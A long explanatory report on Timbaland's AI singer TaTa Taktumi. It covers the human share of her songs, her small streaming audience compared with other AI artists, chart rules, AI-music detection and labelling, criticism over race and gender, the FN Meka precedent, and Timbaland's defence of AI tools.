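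| Decision | "Glitch x Pulse" and the other 2025 songs | "Not So Bad", by the label's account |
|---|---|---|
| Melody and arrangement | Timbaland made a demo, Suno developed it, and he chose a version | People wrote the music, and AI reworked some of their ideas |
| Words | Human songwriters | Human songwriters |
| Voice | Suno generated it, and Timbaland chose and saved it | The unnamed performer |
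| Image | Stage Zero and its partners, with unnamed tools | Undisclosed |
| Release | Stage Zero | Pacific Music Group |

Suno contributed a great deal to the early songs. Timbaland told the *Times* that it could build on his melody and leave him with "a whole other song structure". But he still decided whether to keep or delete what it produced.

People may have changed the structure of the debut single at a late stage. Ratings Game Music, which reviewed the song as "Pulse x Glitch", describes a dance section followed by rap. Particle.news, writing about "Glitch x Pulse", describes a rap opening, a short beatbox break and then melodic pop. If both are right, the makers reversed the order of the song's halves when they reversed the title.

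Particle.news, a weak source, also credits the lyrics to Portillo. The credit is plausible because he helped develop the method of adding human-written words to Suno's music. A publicist also seems to have drafted TaTa's statement in the May press release for someone to approve, since the label "Quote for approval" was left in the text. This is common practice for human pop stars too, but it fits poorly with the claim that TaTa is an autonomous artist.

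The claim that TaTa was "learning" is easier to test, because learning should have visible effects. Outloud Culture promised that audiences would influence its characters in real time. To do this, Stage Zero would need a program that used listeners' responses, such as skips or comments, to change TaTa's later songs or behaviour. The company has never described such a program.

The known tools don't work this way either. A Persona doesn't change when people stream the songs made with it, and the underlying model stays the same until Suno trains a new one. Suno does study which songs its users prefer, but those preferences come from people making their own music, not from TaTa's audience. Her makers can read the comments and change what they do, as any singer's managers can, but then the makers are the ones learning.

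"Autonomous" loosely fits one part of the 2025 project, the voice, if the founders are right that Suno set its phrasing and tone without a human performance to follow. The word does not fit the label's version of "Not So Bad" even in that loose sense. Timbaland described his method better when he told *Variety* that AI should be used "as a collaborator, not as a creator".

### What "85% human" could measure

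Timbaland has given nearly the same figure for the human share of different things. He applied it to the creative process when speaking to ABC News. He told *Variety* that the "Glitch x Pulse" video was "85% human-made" and that AI accounted for "maybe 15% or less". He told the *Times* that people still did "eighty to eighty-five percent of the creative work". A video and a song involve different tools and different people, so careful counts of both would match only by coincidence. He was most likely giving a rough impression that people did most of the work.

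The impression may be fair, but the number depends on what he was counting. Suppose a director makes a three-minute video. For one minute, it shows only filmed dancers on a real set. For the other two minutes, the filmed dancers fill 30 per cent of the picture and an AI-generated city fills the rest. The filming and editing take 340 working hours and cost $95,000. Two artists spend 60 hours generating the city, at a cost of $5,000. Without AI, animators would have needed 600 hours to build it. These figures are invented, but they show how far the answer can move:

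| Measure | Calculation | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Screen time with a filmed person in view | 180 ÷ 180 seconds | 100% |
| Cost | $95,000 ÷ $100,000 | 95% |
| Working hours | 340 ÷ 400 | 85% |
| Area of the picture, averaged over the video | (60 + 0.3 × 120) ÷ 180 | 53% |
| Working hours, counting the city at what it would take by hand | 340 ÷ 940 | 36% |
| Screen time with nothing generated in view | 60 ÷ 180 seconds | 33% |

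Measuring by working hours or cost overstates the human contribution, because AI is fast and cheap. If the two artists had needed only six hours for the same city, the human share of the hours would have risen to 98 per cent, although the video would be the same. Counting hours would also make Timbaland's music look more human as AI saved him more time.

Counting choices is a poor way to measure how much of TaTa is human. People approved everything in the finished video, so it is entirely human if only final decisions count. But a generator also makes many small choices. At MusicGen's rate, it would choose 36,000 tokens for a three-minute song. If a producer made 500 decisions about the same song and each token counted as one more, the human share would be 1.4 per cent. Neither answer is much use, because choosing a singer matters far more than choosing one token. Copyright in the United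 States depends on which parts a person created, not on an overall percentage.

A percentage also doesn't show which parts the software made. If the crew filmed a video and used AI only to replace the lead dancer's face, the video might be 98 per cent human by area even though the star's face was entirely artificial.

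## Who listened, and whether listeners can tell

TaTa had fewer than 2,200 monthly Spotify listeners in March 2026, when Pacific Music Group announced that it had signed her. *TaTa Taktumi signs with PMG at 2,200 monthly Spotify listeners* (Wieduwilt, 2026) reports that figure, along with roughly 45,000 streams for "Glitch x Pulse" five and a half months after its release. Wieduwilt sells courses on promoting AI music, so he isn't neutral, but he has no obvious reason to understate an AI artist's popularity. Spotify also displays such figures publicly, so his readers could have checked them at the time.

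Spotify counts a stream when someone plays a song for at least 30 seconds. A monthly listener is an account that has played the artist at least once in the past 28 days. The song's 45,000 streams over five and a half months come to about 270 a day. They could have come from 45,000 people who each played it once, or from 2,000 who each played it about 22 times. This would be a decent start for an unknown singer without a label, but TaTa had a famous producer, a launch story in *Rolling Stone* and a profile in *The New York Times*.

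The count leaves out YouTube, and Wieduwilt gives no figure for the video's views. It also predates "Not So Bad", and coverage of that single appeared too close to its release to include a useful count. Her total audience is therefore larger than these numbers by an unknown amount.

### AI artists with larger audiences

In October 2025, the ticket-comparison site SeatPick ranked the highest-earning AI artists on Spotify. According to Digital Journal, it collected names from news reports and Spotify playlists, then analysed 20 artists with more than 20,000 monthly listeners each. Five months later, TaTa had about a tenth of that minimum. Obscurest Vinyl, in tenth place, had 5.6 million streams for its 2025 releases alone. The top act, Blow Records, released its first track on 30 June, more than three weeks after Timbaland announced TaTa.

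The best-known act on the list was The Velvet Sundown, a rock band whose music and pictures were AI-generated. According to Pometsey's *Sweet soulless music*, it had released two albums and passed a million streams before anyone realised this. Wieduwilt says it reached 550,000 monthly listeners within 30 days. It still had 268,000 monthly listeners months after its exposure, according to MusicRadar's *Meet the AI 'artist' that's earning four times the average wage*.

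Xania Monet is more like TaTa because a known person is behind her. Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the words, and Suno turns them into R&B and gospel songs. Kristin Robinson of *Billboard* told Science Friday that Jones signed a reportedly multi-million-dollar deal with Hallwood Media in September 2025, and that many in the music industry saw it as a turning point. TheGrio's *Timbaland teams with Suno and Warner to redefine artist power* reports that in November, a month after TaTa's debut, Timbaland told his Instagram followers to listen to Monet because she was "killing it". By the summer of 2026, she had more than half a million Spotify listeners, according to Complex.

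| AI artist | Monthly Spotify listeners | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| TaTa Taktumi | Under 2,200 | March 2026 |
| Obscurest Vinyl | 82,190 | October 2025 |
| The Velvet Sundown | 268,000 | October 2025 |
| Xania Monet | More than 500,000 | Summer 2026 |

Kapwing, which sells AI editing software, reports about 595 million combined streams for the ten leading AI artists on Spotify in its study *The Most Streamed and Top-Earning AI Music Artists*. Paste Magazine's *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million* covers these results, which are from July 2026. Enlly Blue, an invented blues singer in a 1950s style, had more than 95 million streams, over two thousand times the March count for "Glitch x Pulse".

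The dollar figures in the study are less reliable than the stream counts. Countrytown's *New Study Reveals Country Music's Highest-Earning AI Artists* explains that Kapwing multiplied each artist's Spotify streams by an average payment of $0.004. At that rate, the debut single would have earned about $180.

Some of the largest audiences credited to AI music are open to doubt. Masters of Prophecy, a synth-rock act, gained 30 million YouTube subscribers in less than a year, which the researchers Ryan Broderick and Adam Bumas called "suspicious". Kapwing was unsure whether its top YouTube earner, Cherry 葵 Nightcore, belonged on the list, because the woman who runs the channel says she remixes music with ordinary production equipment.

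Both rankings also drew on acts that had already attracted attention, so they can't show how an average AI artist performs. Suno's users were making 7 million songs a day in late 2025, according to an investor presentation that Robinson obtained, and nearly all of them must have had almost no audience. TaTa did far worse than the successful AI artists, but she probably did better than most people who upload a generated song.

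### What the charts count

Several AI artists have entered the *Billboard* charts, which rank music in the United States each week. *Billboard* counts different things for each chart, so only some of them measure a large audience.

| Chart | What *Billboard* counts | AI-made or AI-assisted entry |
|---|---|---|
| Country Digital Song Sales | Paid downloads | Breaking Rust, No. 1, November 2025 |
| Rock Digital Song Sales | Paid downloads | Enlly Blue, No. 15, October 2025 |
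| Adult R&B Airplay | Plays on radio stations of that format | Xania Monet, No. 30, November 2025 |
| Hot Gospel Songs | Streams, radio play and downloads | Xania Monet, No. 3, 2025 |
| Hot 100 | Streams, radio play and downloads, in all genres | Fenix Flexin, No. 58, summer 2026 |

Breaking Rust is a country act whose maker had not come forward when "Walk My Walk" topped a US chart. heise online's *Walk My Walk* called this the first time an AI song had led a US ranking, and correctly specified that the ranking covered digital sales. Few people still pay to download songs they can stream, so a song can top a sales chart with few buyers. If one country song has a million streams and 500 downloads in a week, and another has 20,000 streams and 2,000 downloads, the second ranks higher on the sales chart even though far fewer people heard it.

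A small group can also push a song up the iTunes charts by buying it in bulk. Apple bases those charts on downloads, so a track can rise without many streams, as the newsletter Generative AI Art pointed out when writing about IngaRose, an AI singer created by the South Carolina producer Dallas Little. Sales charts in general have this weakness, which doesn't show that Breaking Rust's supporters exploited it. "Walk My Walk" did have a real following, since Mixmag Asia found it in more than 150,000 TikTok videos.

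The Express Tribune's *AI singer breaks Billboard barrier* (2025) reports Monet's entry into Adult R&B Airplay as a first for an AI artist. That chart measures radio play, so her entry reflects the choices of station programmers rather than listeners.

The Hot 100 is the hardest of these charts to enter, because it combines all three measures and covers every genre. The chart successes discussed on Science Friday were on genre charts, although the programme's web page placed AI artists on the "Billboard top 100" in March 2026. That summer, "Rubberz" by Fenix Flexin, a rapper from the Los Angeles group Shoreline Mafia, became the first song on the Hot 100 that people widely identified as AI-made. It peaked at No. 58, according to both Defector and Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026).

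Before "Rubberz" came out, listeners suspected that it was made with AI, but Fenix and his producer, Purps on the Beat, denied it. In late July another producer, Medasin, showed that he could easily reproduce the song's singing style with Treblo, a song generator formerly called Sonauto. He also noticed the word "Sonauto" in the name of an early audio file. Fenix then posted the stems to prove that he had made the song himself. Medasin answered that anyone can split a finished track into stems, and that Fenix had layered his own voice over the generated one. *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer Was Made With* (Catlin, 2026) reports that in August Fenix told a fan that he had never denied using AI and that it had nothing to do with the recording process. "AI-assisted" is therefore the safest description, although Medasin's evidence suggests that the software made most of the song.

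"Rubberz" may not strictly have been the first. Robinson said a "shocking number" of professional songwriters and producers had told her, mostly off the record, that they used Suno in writing sessions. Many of them thought the Hot 100 already included songs with undisclosed AI passages.

*Billboard*'s policy on AI artists is unclear. In November 2025, DJRobBlog noticed that a song with enough points for the Hot 100 was missing from it, and inferred that *Billboard* reserved that chart for human artists. But the song's makers were trying to get it back onto streaming services at the time, so *Billboard* may have left it off for another reason. "Rubberz" doesn't settle the question, because Fenix is a real rapper and was still denying the claims while the song climbed.

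### Why TaTa drew fewer listeners

The play counts can weaken some explanations for TaTa's small audience, but they can't establish the right one.

Listeners' knowledge that TaTa was AI-generated is the most obvious reason she may have lost some plays, but such knowledge did not prevent other AI artists from succeeding. Everyone who followed TaTa's launch knew that she was artificial, whereas The Velvet Sundown first built its audience in secret. However, Monet kept hundreds of thousands of listeners after *Billboard* had written about her at length, and IngaRose climbed the iTunes chart with a notice about AI on her Instagram page.

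TaTa had also released very little music. Enlly Blue had six albums by June 2026, according to ArtistDirect's *Human Musicians Reclaim AI-Generated Hit "Through My Soul"* (2026), and each extra song gives listeners another chance to find the artist, directly or through a playlist. Having more songs probably explains part of the difference, but not most of it. If each album had ten songs, Enlly Blue's 95 million streams would average about 1.6 million a song, 35 times the count for "Glitch x Pulse".

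Robinson's theory is that AI music does best in niche styles that tend to follow a formula, such as country, gospel and 1950s throwback rock, because a simple structure and familiar lyrics make it easier to generate a convincing song. "Glitch x Pulse" doesn't fit that description because it switches between dance-pop and rap partway through. "Rubberz", a synth-pop song by a rapper, doesn't fit it well either, so genre can be only part of the answer.

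Short videos may matter more. "A Million Colors", a song that a creator called Vinih Pray made with Suno, spread through hundreds of thousands of TikTok videos, including one of Kylie Jenner doing her makeup. People who hear a song behind someone else's video don't have to know or care who the singer is. Stage Zero, by contrast, introduced TaTa in June and released her first song in October. It's hard to tell how much videos help a song, though, because popular songs also attract more videos.

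Timbaland's fame probably brought TaTa more news coverage than listeners. His earlier hits featured singers with their own fans, such as Aaliyah and Justin Timberlake, and he could not transfer those fans to a new character. Fenix, by contrast, already had a following as a performer when he released "Rubberz". This explanation is conjecture. The hostile reaction to TaTa's video may also have put people off, but that is conjecture too, since controversy can make people curious enough to listen.

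### Whether listeners can tell

The most quoted evidence comes from a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, which the French streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos carried out in October 2025. Each person heard three songs, two of them fully AI-generated, and 97 per cent failed to identify which were AI. People soon generalised this result to listeners' ability to recognise AI music. Robinson said on Science Friday that 97 per cent of listeners could not tell the difference, and ArtistDirect made much the same claim.

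The test doesn't support a claim that broad. If passing meant judging all three songs correctly, someone who flipped a coin for each would pass one time in eight:

½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%

Only 3 per cent passed, whereas about 12.5 per cent should have passed by guessing. Either the songs misled listeners, perhaps because the human one sounded artificial, or the survey counted "don't know" as a failure. A person who judged two of the three songs correctly would also have failed. With only three songs, the result depends heavily on which ones the researchers picked.

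A smaller experiment from 2025, *Echoes of Humanity* by Flavio Figueiredo and colleagues, had a stronger design. The researchers paired human-made songs with songs that ordinary users had made with Suno, and asked listeners to pick out the generated song in each pair. Listeners did this more reliably when the two songs were similar, and they mostly cited vocals and technical flaws as their reasons. A slightly wrong voice is easier to notice when comparing two similar pop songs than when comparing a folk song with a techno track.

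AI songs are harder to spot in everyday listening than in either test, because people hear one song at a time and nobody has warned them that it may be artificial. Robinson thought it was easy to be fooled on a phone speaker, and she counted herself among the 97 per cent, although she said her job had made her better than most people at spotting AI music. Medasin's analysis of "Rubberz" suggests that a producer who knows the software can recognize patterns in its output.

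#### Whether an AI label lowers liking

TaTa's listeners rarely had to guess whether she was AI-generated, since her publicity mentioned AI before she had released a song. The more relevant question in her case is whether people enjoy the same music less once they know AI was involved.

Daniel Shank and colleagues tested whether people like music less when they think an AI composed it. *AI Composer Bias* (2023) reports three experiments with excerpts of electronic and classical music. In the first, listeners rated each excerpt and guessed who had composed it. They gave lower ratings to music they thought was by an AI, but they may have guessed AI because they disliked the music. In the second, the researchers therefore told people that an electronic piece was by an AI or by a human, and this made no difference to how much they liked it. In the third, they did the same with classical music,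 and the people who believed an AI had composed it liked it less.

The researchers suggested that labeling electronic music as AI-made changes little because the music already sounds artificial. If so, the label should hurt TaTa's glitchy dance-pop less than a gospel ballad by Xania Monet. But Monet has more plays, which is another sign that labels alone don't explain TaTa's small audience. The experiments also predate Suno and tested beliefs about a composer. People may react more strongly to an artificial singer, because they would otherwise take the voice as a sign of someone's feelings.

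In the Deezer and Ipsos survey, 80 per cent of respondents wanted services to clearly label fully AI-generated music, though people can want a label and still enjoy the music.

### How streaming services label and detect AI songs

Deezer uses software that detects fully generated songs from the leading models, including Suno's and Udio's, according to *Fake AI Artists Are Topping the Charts in 2026*. Deezer labels these songs for listeners and keeps them out of its recommendations.

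Deezer's researchers have traced one sign of AI-generated music to the generator's decoder, which rebuilds the sound in fixed steps and leaves small, regularly spaced peaks in the recording's frequencies. People don't notice these peaks, but software can find them. A new model can leave a different pattern, so the software needs updating as generators change.

Treblo released a narrower detector in August 2026, which recognizes only songs made with Treblo. Stereogum's staff uploaded "Rubberz", and the result was "Very likely Treblo". The company says the tool wrongly flags fewer than one song in 10,000. That rate is impressive for checking one suspicious song, but less so for searching a whole catalogue. Suppose a service scans a million songs, 1,000 of them made with Treblo, and the tool catches 900 of those. At the advertised error rate, it would also flag about 100 of the other 999,000,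 so about a tenth of its flags would be wrong.

Apple Music relies mostly on suppliers to disclose AI-generated music. In March 2026 it introduced Transparency Tags, which labels and distributors use to declare AI-generated content when they deliver a song. A supplier who expects a tag to reduce plays has a reason to leave it off. The tags also don't limit where a song can chart. Eddie Dalton, another of Dallas Little's AI singers, held 11 places in the iTunes Top 100 at once.

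Spotify also leaves disclosure largely to suppliers, but has added its own measures. In April 2026 it introduced a "Verified by Spotify" badge to help listeners find human artists. In October it announced that it had removed more than 50 million "slop and spam tracks" from its recommendations that year (Nteso, 2026, *Spotify Removed Over 50 Million "AI Slop" and Spam Tracks From Recommendations*). That total combines AI songs with other spam. Removing a song from recommendations doesn't delete it, so an artist whose fans search for her by name would lose less than one who depends on playlists.

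In January 2026 Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to listeners, went furthest by banning music made wholly or in substantial part by AI. It also asked users to report songs that appeared to break the rule. YouTube took a middle course and, since May 2026, has automatically labelled videos in which its systems detect "significant photorealistic AI use" that the uploader hasn't declared. That wording refers to images, so a video with an AI-generated song over an ordinary photograph might not be labelled.

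In August 2026, The Next Web's *AI music has reached the charts* reported that the industry had no agreed way to label machine-made music. In November, Monaheng's *The AI Music 'Revolution' Is Getting Stranger by the Day* (2026) reported that services were still struggling to contain it. Outsiders have begun to certify human music instead. The advertising agency TBWA\Chiat\Day created Played by Humans, which scans songs for traces of AI and gives a stamp to those that pass. By June it had scanned more than 1.6 million tracks.

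A simple choice between "AI" and "human" would also fit few songs. SIQA has published a weekly chart of AI music since January 2026. It reported that only 19 per cent of the AI tracks submitted in its first quarter were fully generated, according to *AI Artists Are Topping the Charts in 2026*. The rest involved some human performance or production, as TaTa's songs do.

TaTa's two singles would probably be treated differently under these rules. Stage Zero released "Glitch x Pulse" before Apple introduced its tags. If the voice came from Suno, as the founders' account implies, the song would break Bandcamp's rule, and Deezer's software might well detect it. "Not So Bad" came out two months after the tags, so Pacific Music Group had to decide what to declare. If a person sang it, as the label says, a detector built for fully generated songs could easily miss it, and Bandcamp would have to decide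 whether the AI-assisted parts were substantial. In its announcements, the label mentions AI prominently but doesn't say how it tagged the song for streaming services. A listener who finds "Not So Bad" in a playlist may therefore know less about how it was made than someone who has read the press release.

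## Objections to TaTa's race, gender and style, and Timbaland's replies

Critics attacked TaTa mainly after Timbaland announced her in June 2025 and again after the "Glitch x Pulse" video that October. Some objected that a non-Black character was rapping in a Black style, some that men were selling an invented young Asian woman, and some that her music could express nothing. Timbaland has argued at length with people who say AI music lacks expression, but he seems never to have directly answered the complaints about race and gender.

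### How widely people objected

Hundreds of people complained within days of the launch, according to AllHipHop's *Timbaland Changes His Tune As Backlash Over AI Artist Intensifies*, but journalists often quoted the same few. One commenter's "You're a legend man but this isn't it" appears in both AllHipHop's *Timbaland Taunts Critics After Backlash Over AI Artist* and The Daily Dot's *Unc went out sad*. CLEO TV's *The Internet Drags Music Video For Timbaland's AI Artist TaTa* describes what "fans believe" without figures. Angry people are more likely to comment than indifferent ones, so the comments can't show what most listeners thought. Sportskeeda also found commenters who supported Timbaland.

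Some of the mockery contained no argument. The rapper JID joked about Timbaland's hairline, and Happy Mag's *Roast away, but at least Timbaland is not afraid of the future* quotes the joke before defending Timbaland. VICE's *Timbaland Defends Pro-AI Stance in Lengthy IG Post* later listed JID among artists "wholly against" AI music, though the joke is weak evidence of that view.

There appears to be no survey about TaTa, and the nearest figures concern AI in general. Michigan Public, which carried an NPR critic's essay on TaTa, cites a 2023 Pew finding that 52 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. It also cites a late 2024 study in which Gallup and Telescope estimated that 99 per cent of Americans had used a product with AI in the previous week, most without realising it. People can evidently dislike AI and still use it, so neither figure predicts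 how they would react to a virtual singer.

### A Black style and a non-Black character

The complaint about race concerns the rap in "Glitch x Pulse", which includes the lines "I put ice on my shooter / he gonna duck immigration". A shooter is a gunman, and "ice" means diamonds, probably with a pun on ICE, the US immigration agency. Blake quotes an X user who accused Timbaland of making a character who isn't Black act out Black culture so that he could "exploit without guilt". AllHipHop's *Timbaland Sparks Outrage With AI-Generated Artist Accused Of Cultural Appropriation* quotes the same post.

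The user didn't spell out the reasoning, but it probably starts from the fact that Black musicians created rap. A non-Black rapper who borrows their style has to face Black colleagues and listeners, who may demand credit or respect. On this reading, TaTa never has to face anyone because she is invented, and her owners keep the money.

AllHipHop printed remarks by Timbaland beside this complaint, but he had made them to *Variety* a month earlier, before the video came out, and he was talking about how much AI he used, not about race. His best reply would be that he is Black and has spent three decades shaping this style. He also produced hits for Justin Timberlake and Nelly Furtado, so non-Black singers have long performed over his beats.

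That answer covers his own style but not the work of the other Black musicians whose recordings were used to train the software. Kokayi, a Grammy-nominated emcee, mostly defended AI as a tool in *Tata... for Now*, but he thought musicians were right to distrust software "trained on our voices, our styles" without credit or payment. Vernon Reid, the guitarist of the rock band Living Colour, was harsher about a Mississippi blues song that a *Rolling Stone* writer had made with Suno. According to Michigan Public, he saw in it an old wish to separate "despised humanity from its creative output".

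Music Business Worldwide reported in March 2026 that the performer has Filipino heritage, which doesn't rule out Black ancestry. If she performs TaTa's later songs, the argument becomes a more familiar one about who may perform hip-hop, and she could join it.

### FN Meka, the virtual rapper of 2022

The closest precedent is FN Meka, a green-haired, computer-animated rapper that Capitol Records signed and dropped within two weeks in August 2022. Brandon Le, who designed costumes for video-game characters, created FN Meka in 2019. He ran the company behind the character, Factory New, with Anthony Martini, a former artist manager.

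In a 2021 interview with Music Business Worldwide, *This robot rapper has 9m followers on TikTok*, Martini described FN Meka as a product of AI. He said Factory New's software analysed popular songs and recommended lyrics, chords, melody and tempo. A person performed the vocals, but the company was working towards a computer that could write and perform its own words. Martini thought this would be a more efficient way to find stars. He said record labels succeeded with 1 per cent of their artists, so a company that built artists from proven elements would double the industry's rate if it reached 2 per cent.

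By August 2022, FN Meka had 10 million TikTok followers. Capitol released "Florida Water", FN Meka's single with the rapper Gunna. Kahn and Oreskovic (2022) noted in *Capitol Records’ new A.I. artist could signal the future* that the label's announcement was vague about how much of the music came from AI.

The song repeatedly used the N-word, and an old Instagram post showed a prison officer beating FN Meka. On 23 August, the activist group Industry Blackout called the character "an amalgamation of gross stereotypes", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Capitol drops ‘robot rapper’ FN Meka*. Gunna was in jail at the time, and the group argued that he faced real consequences for the kind of lyrics the character could perform without risk. It demanded that Capitol end the partnership, apologise, and give the money spent on the project to charities for young Black artists and to marketing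 its own Black artists. Two hours later, Capitol apologised and announced that it had cut ties with FN Meka. Its statement didn't mention the money. Capitol had paid no advance for the signing.

Kyle the Hooligan, a Black rapper from Houston, then disputed the story about AI. "It wasn't no AI," he said in VICE's *We Spoke to the Actual Artist Behind FN Meka*. He said he had written and performed FN Meka's first three songs and raised the pitch of his voice to disguise it. He also said Factory New promised him a share in the character, never paid him, and replaced him with another performer.

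Martini left the project that week. In a statement printed in Stereogum's *FN Meka*, he said that Black performers had always written and performed the vocals, and that he had talked about AI to "create intrigue". He declined to name Kyle's successor, according to Complete Music Update's *FN Meka spokesperson Anthony Martini quits project* (2022). His admission covers only the vocals, so software may have suggested some of the chords or melodies, but Factory New never showed that it had.

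| | FN Meka | TaTa |
|---|---|---|
| Public founders | Martini, who is white, and Le, who is Asian | Timbaland, who is Black, with Mudaliar and Portillo |
| Character's appearance | A Black male cyborg to some writers, racially ambiguous to others | A young Asian woman |
| First account of the vocals | A person performed words that AI had suggested | Suno generated the voice, and people wrote the words |
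| Later account | Black performers wrote and performed all the vocals | A Filipino American performer sings on "Not So Bad" |
| Audience when a label signed the character | 10 million TikTok followers | Under 2,200 monthly Spotify listeners |
| Label's conduct | Capitol left within two weeks of announcing the deal | Pacific Music Group signed her five months after the criticism of her video |

Both companies first emphasized software and later emphasized people. Stage Zero's early claim is more believable than Martini's because its founders named the program and the feature they used, and any subscriber could try them. Martini mentioned only a "proprietary" technology that outsiders couldn't examine.

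Industry Blackout's argument about risk also applies to TaTa, although her published lyrics contain no racial slur and one of her owners is a Black musician who has long worked in the style. An invented rapper can boast about a gunman hiding from immigration officers without risking arrest or deportation.

After TaTa's launch, Martini himself compared the project with FN Meka in *What I learned creating the first virtual rap star*. He recalled the people who had made FN Meka and concluded that AI is "the brush", not the artist. He also wrote that he had never wanted to replace artists, although in 2021 he had promised a company with "no human artists on our roster".

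### Men selling an invented woman

NPR's critic found "something off about a man puppeteering a femme-presenting virtual idol". The critic thought Timbaland was selling a female voice without paying a woman for it or giving her any creative say. NextShark, an Asian American news site, reported that some commenters asked why Stage Zero had not chosen a living Asian performer.

The three founders of Stage Zero and the four founders of Pacific Music Group are all men. All-male founding teams are common in the music business, but TaTa, unlike a human woman who sings for a male producer, can't refuse a lyric, hire a lawyer or leave. Some executives have said openly that they'd like to avoid such trouble with artists. Roy LaManna, whose distribution company later worked with Factory New, told Music Business Worldwide in 2020 that a virtual artist "doesn't get old, it doesn't get angry, it doesn't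 argue with you". He gave Taylor Swift's public dispute with the manager Scooter Braun as an example of the trouble an artist can cause. LaManna had no part in TaTa, but her critics suspect that she was attractive to her makers for the same reasons.

Timbaland gave them some reason for that suspicion. On 6 June 2025, he posted a clip of the music executive Ray Daniels, who said that producers stop working with artists because artists are never satisfied. Daniels also compared TaTa to Mickey Mouse and Bugs Bunny, whom he called AI characters. In his view, Timbaland was simply making a character who could sing and sell products, as children's television had always done.

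The Source's *Timbaland Defends AI ‘Artist’ TaTa Amid Creative Backlash* answered that artists had drawn those characters and real people had voiced them. Daniels was right that companies have long owned characters, including female ones, without much protest, but an actress who voices a cartoon normally gets paid. If Suno generated TaTa's voice in 2025, no woman was paid to perform it, which was the critic's point.

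If a woman really sings on "Not So Bad", that partly answers the objection, because she can earn money and disagree with her producers. However, the label hasn't named her or published her terms, and an anonymous singer is easy to replace. Kyle the Hooligan's disguised voice helped make FN Meka popular, but Factory New carried on without him.

### Whether the music expresses anything

Young Guru, Jay-Z's longtime engineer, made the fullest case against TaTa as art. He wrote to Timbaland on Instagram that "human expression can never be reduced to this", and argued with him in the comments on Daniels's clip. Guru said that an artist starts with a blank page and finds their own style, and that a child learning an instrument gains things that a person using AI misses. He added that if copying the result were enough, nobody would need Timbaland either: "I can just copy you with AI."

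Timbaland replied that the tools don't work by themselves and a user has to learn them and bring a vision. He and Guru continued the argument in an Instagram livestream of more than four hours. RouteNote, which sells samples and beats and so has an interest in the matter, published a summary unfavourable to Timbaland. Timbaland praised the speed of AI, while Guru said that music is supposed to be difficult because artists develop through the struggle.

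NPR's critic agreed that personal style comes from trial and error, and gave Timbaland's career as the example. This is a weak argument against Timbaland's use of Suno, because he had practised for decades before using it, but it is stronger against a beginner who starts with the software. Guru was also thinking of beginners when he told Timbaland that his own students worshipped him and would decide that "if Tim can do it", they could, according to Complex's *Mike Dean Suggests Timbaland's Support of AI Music Is About Money*.

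Guru and the critic both wrote before anyone outside the project had heard a TaTa song, so they were judging the method. Some opponents thought the quality of the songs didn't matter. The commenter who called Timbaland a legend also told him that it "doesn't matter if the 'songs' are good", because art is human expression.

CLEO TV reports that commenters mocked the vocal delivery in "Glitch x Pulse", while Ratings Game Music gave the song full marks. Timbaland had called recent music "soulless" in a podcast, and other commenters used the remark to criticize him. The Express Tribune quotes one who wrote that AI was finally making music "as empty as Timbaland said ours was".

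The critic's essay does praise an artist who uses an artificial voice, the composer Holly Herndon. She trained a model on her own singing and used it to explore new vocal techniques, and she decides what to do with it. Suno's Voices tool would let TaTa's performer do something similar.

### Timbaland's defence

Timbaland first responded by mocking his critics. The day after he announced TaTa, he posted an AI-generated video in which cartoon animals defended him. A giraffe-like singer told people who thought AI was ruining music to "cry me a river", a reference to the Justin Timberlake hit Timbaland had produced. Another animal said critics' songs were "barely mixed", so nobody would train AI on them. The video annoyed people who might have listened to an argument. Timbaland had just held a competition for independent musicians, and some now suspected he had used their entries as training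 data. He denied it, and the accusers offered only the timing as evidence.

Later that day he wrote, "I know I'm trolling but let's have a real conversation." He said that he loved his independent artists and would keep working with real ones. He has kept that promise at least in part by making the mixtape *Resurrection* with Chlöe Bailey, which Apple dates to 19 June 2026. *Timbaland Slid Into Chlöe's DMs After Seeing Her Making Beats* (Winslow, 2026) reports that he contacted her himself after seeing a video of her making beats. TaTa has therefore not replaced human singers in his own work, though this doesn't show how AI singers will affect other people's jobs.

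Timbaland's best argument is about taste. He told *Variety* that someone who doesn't know what a bridge or a quarter note is won't get good results from AI, and that users without taste will produce "slop". Suno was built for people who know no music theory and can make songs for them, but a knowledgeable producer can give it a better demo and reject more of what it returns. Reviewers who heard Timbaland's style in "Glitch x Pulse" give some support to his claim that his own contribution remains in the finished song, though a listener who accepts this can still object that nobody sang it.

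In November 2025, Timbaland posted a longer defence that he may not have written. VICE treats it as his own writing, but Bras Nevares's *Mike Dean Drags Timbaland For Supporting A.I. Music* says Timbaland reposted another producer's thoughts. The text argues that people want art made by humans but care "less and less about how it's made". It also warns that an endless stream of generated music would be boring and dystopian. Timbaland presumably agreed with most of it, since he posted it.

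The producer Mike Dean wondered in a comment how much money "that company" had given Timbaland to say all this. Timbaland replied, "Come on man." He is openly an adviser to Suno, so he has an interest in its success whatever it pays him, but his arguments still need to be answered on their merits.

### Auto-Tune, sampling and Suno

Timbaland argues that people denounced earlier tools as cheating and then got used to them. In June 2025, one of the cartoon animals said, "Autotune is AI baby." During the livestream, Timbaland also likened Suno to sampling, the pitch editor Melodyne and the sound modules of the 1990s, which came with ready-made sounds and loops.

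Auto-Tune, which dates from 1997, measures the pitch of a recorded voice and moves it to the nearest note in a chosen scale. Suppose a singer aims for the A at 440 hertz and sings 430. Engineers measure the error in cents, or hundredths of a semitone:

1200 × log₂(440 ÷ 430) ≈ 40 cents

When Auto-Tune raises a singer's note by 40 cents, it keeps her words, her timing and most of her tone, and it can't work without her recording. A Suno Persona produces the whole performance without needing a singer's recording. The comparison with Auto-Tune therefore suits Timbaland better than it suits TaTa, because the software alters his demo much as Auto-Tune alters a voice.

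Sampling is a closer match, because a producer who samples a record uses someone else's performance without asking them to play again. Young Guru objected that a sample keeps the creative fingerprint of the people who made it. A sample also comes from a record that the producer can name, so the owners can give permission and collect a fee. Kokayi points out that hip-hop samples brought older musicians royalties from recordings they thought had stopped earning money. A generated voice draws on many recordings, and a listener usually can't tell which. But in the early years producers often sampled without permission too, and the system of fees came later. Music companies could also develop a way to pay for training data.

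Sound modules may be Timbaland's best example, because a producer who uses a ready-made loop accepts musical choices that somebody else made, and few listeners now mind. Kokayi's example, the 808 drum machine, is weaker because its user decides where every beat falls, though he is right that it expanded rhythm without eliminating drummers.

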